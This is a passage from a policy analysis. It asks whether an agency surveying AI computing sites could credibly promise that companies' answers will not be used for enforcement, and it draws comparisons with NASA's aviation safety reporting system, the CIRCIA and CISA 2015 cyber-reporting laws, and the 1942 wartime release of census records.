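But the money would come from taxpayers, not from the official who opened the files. If a new statute made the release lawful, a company would have a claim only if the pledge were a contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress outlawed an accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. A contract is probably the closest one Congress can come to binding the next, since the later Congress can break it but may have to pay. Courts might not extend the 1996 ruling's reasoning to a wartime emergency or a mandatory survey.

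### Aviation reports that the regulator never sees

American aviation has used some of these devices for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

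The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started its own reporting program in 1975. The program received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. The FAA then agreed to pay for a system run by NASA, which began taking reports in April 1976.

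This is some of the best evidence that people care who receives a report, since the same pilots ignored one agency and wrote to the other. But James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so the difference can't be attributed to the change of recipient alone.

NASA, which is separate from the FAA, collects the reports on a form that has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Staff may use the strip to call with questions, but they then stamp it and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using the reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, so the FAA can't use them as leads either.

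The protection has limits, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

- NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, with the names still on them.
- The FAA may act on a violation that it learns about from another source.
- In that case it waives the fine or license suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

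The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time, whereas in *St. Regis* a company's own copy of its report could be used against it.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management. The FAA sponsors the program, so it is not a neutral judge, but pilots and their unions would have had good reason to publicize a breach, and pilots have kept reporting.

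The program's legal basis is weaker than its record. The circular does not have the force of law. The regulation does, but the FAA could amend it without asking Congress. In 1979, three years after NASA began running the program, the FAA's administrator announced a plan to modify it. The program probably owes much of its survival to the low value of any one report for enforcement. Disciplining a pilot for an honest mistake is worth little compared with a steady supply of warnings, so *B* is nearly always small.

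A compute survey could easily have an outside agency collect the reports, as NASA does for pilots, but deleting the identifying details would be harder. Once NASA removes them, nobody can tell which of thousands of pilots misheard an instruction, whereas a record of a 400-megawatt site would identify its owner even without a name. EIA also needs to know which company answered so it can compare that company's figures from year to year. NASA's exception for crimes would be a bigger problem for Dry Fork. A willful export violation is a crime, so if EIA followed NASA's rules, it would send any form that revealed one to the Justice Department with the company's name on it.

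### Cyber-incident reports that regulators may read

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, is closer to a compute survey because it will require companies to report. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Many of these companies answer to regulators who could punish them for poor security.

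Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use information that it obtained "solely" through these reports to regulate the company, including through enforcement. Nobody may obtain the report through discovery or use it in a trial, hearing or other proceeding, and the same protection covers drafts and other documents that the company created only to prepare the report. The law is stronger than CIPSEA in these respects because it directly restricts the regulators who might want the data and protects papers in the company's own files.

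It is much weaker in others. Another part of the U.S. Code requires CISA to make reports available to other agencies within 24 hours, so a regulator may be able to read a report that it is not allowed to use. Picking a company to investigate because of its report would arguably break the ban, but the company would struggle to prove that the report was the reason. The word "solely" also lets a regulator act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere, perhaps from a newspaper.

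The ban does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Investigators may use reports to prosecute crimes arising from the incident, and agencies may use them to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. A company can also lose its protection by failing to respond adequately when CISA asks about a suspected unreported incident. An answer to that request is protected like any other report, but if CISA doesn't receive an adequate one within 72 hours, it may issue a subpoena. The U.S. Code then allows CISA to give what it learns to the Attorney General or a regulator for use in enforcement or prosecution.

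That last exception would suit a compute survey well, because it gives companies a reason to answer promptly and puts only those that hold out at risk. The exception for serious economic harm would not suit one, because an official could fit many smuggling cases under it.

Nobody knows yet how companies will respond to the mandate. On November 10, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule was still under White House review, more than a year after Congress's deadline.

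The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an older law with more of a record, protects companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. It bans the use of that information in regulation and enforcement, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Congress set the law to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse. It came back into force on November 12, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, and has since depended on short extensions. The latest ends on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

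The Congressional Research Service warns in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that companies might share less without the protections. So far there is little sign of this. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers. This is one person's impression, and Dry Fork would be giving away much more than these companies do, since a malicious web address rarely incriminates the company that reports it.

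A compute statute should copy the 2015 law's rule, set out in the U.S. Code, that the protections continue to cover information companies shared before the law expired. Congress could still take that protection away deliberately, but not just by missing a deadline.

### The devices against a law like that of 1942

Section 1402, the wartime clause that opened census records to other agencies, is the hardest test because it made the releases lawful. In the table, each device is assumed to be the only one in force when Congress passed Section 1402.

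| Device | Answers collected before the law | Answers collected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on use as evidence | No protection from wartime planners, who did not need a court | The same |
| Clause requiring later laws to name it | None, once Congress named it | None |
| Collecting agency outside the enforcing department | None, because Congress could open any agency's records | None |
| Early deletion | Full protection for records already destroyed | Only until Congress ordered the agency to keep them |
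| Totals computed first | Protection for individual figures, unless the organizations had kept their numbers | Only until Congress ordered companies to report directly |
| Automatic suspension of reporting | None | Companies could stop answering, unless Congress repealed the suspension too |
| Damages | None under a statute; possibly a payment under a contract | The same |

Only deleting answers or combining them into totals early would have protected those already collected, and the deletion would have had to happen quickly. Congress passed the clause in March 1942, less than two years after the 1940 census. If the Census Bureau had destroyed the names by then, it could not have given the Secret Service its list in 1943. But it could still have supplied tables of where Japanese Americans lived, because those didn't require names.

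These two devices work because they block every later use, including good ones. The War Production Board wanted factory returns partly to plan production. Without those returns, it would have had to question manufacturers again during the war. Anyone who proposes deleting compute data early has to accept a similar delay in an emergency, when the government may badly need to know where the chips are.

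### Could a compute office be believed?

The best argument that it could is that investigators can get some of the facts elsewhere, so the files would add less. Suppose the facts in EIA's files are worth 150 to investigators in a crisis, but BIS can get facts worth 100 through its own subpoenas and forms. A breach then gains only 50, which is less than the 90 it would lose. A separate enforcement form therefore also protects the statistical one, because officials with a lawful way to get the facts have less reason to take them from EIA's files.

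The dominance of a few operators helps in one respect, because the national total depends so heavily on them that the government could not expect to keep getting the statistics if it broke the promise. Large companies can also afford to look for a breach, sue over it and lobby Congress, as businesses did after *St. Regis*. Compute figures go out of date quickly, so EIA could delete individual answers after two or three years without losing much that planners need.

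The argument against mostly concerns emergencies. If officials believe that an unknown cluster is helping a hostile government design weapons, they will want its location that day. A new BIS form would take months, while EIA would already have a list of about 1,400 sites. The files might then add nearly the whole 150, and few people would defend the secrecy for the sake of better electricity forecasts. Congress opened education surveys to terrorism investigators 45 days after September 11, though those records were far less obviously useful than a list of computing sites would be.

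The largest operators may be afraid to sue or to stop reporting after a breach, because they need export licenses, grid connections and often federal contracts. A suspension clause or a right to damages would then give them little protection.

A compute office could probably make a believable promise that its data wouldn't be used for ordinary enforcement, such as an antitrust inquiry or a routine smuggling case. CIPSEA already forbids that use, and Congress could strengthen the ban by adding protection for file copies, fixed damages and a deletion schedule. The office could not credibly promise that the files would stay confidential in a national emergency. Companies' lawyers know this, and they might trust the rest of the pledge less if it implied otherwise.

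EIA can also reduce the temptation by asking for less. For example, its survey could still omit the question of who rents a site's chips. Planners need to know how much power a site draws and perhaps how many chips it has, but they rarely need the renter's name. That name may be the most valuable entry on the form for an investigator looking for a particular Chinese customer.
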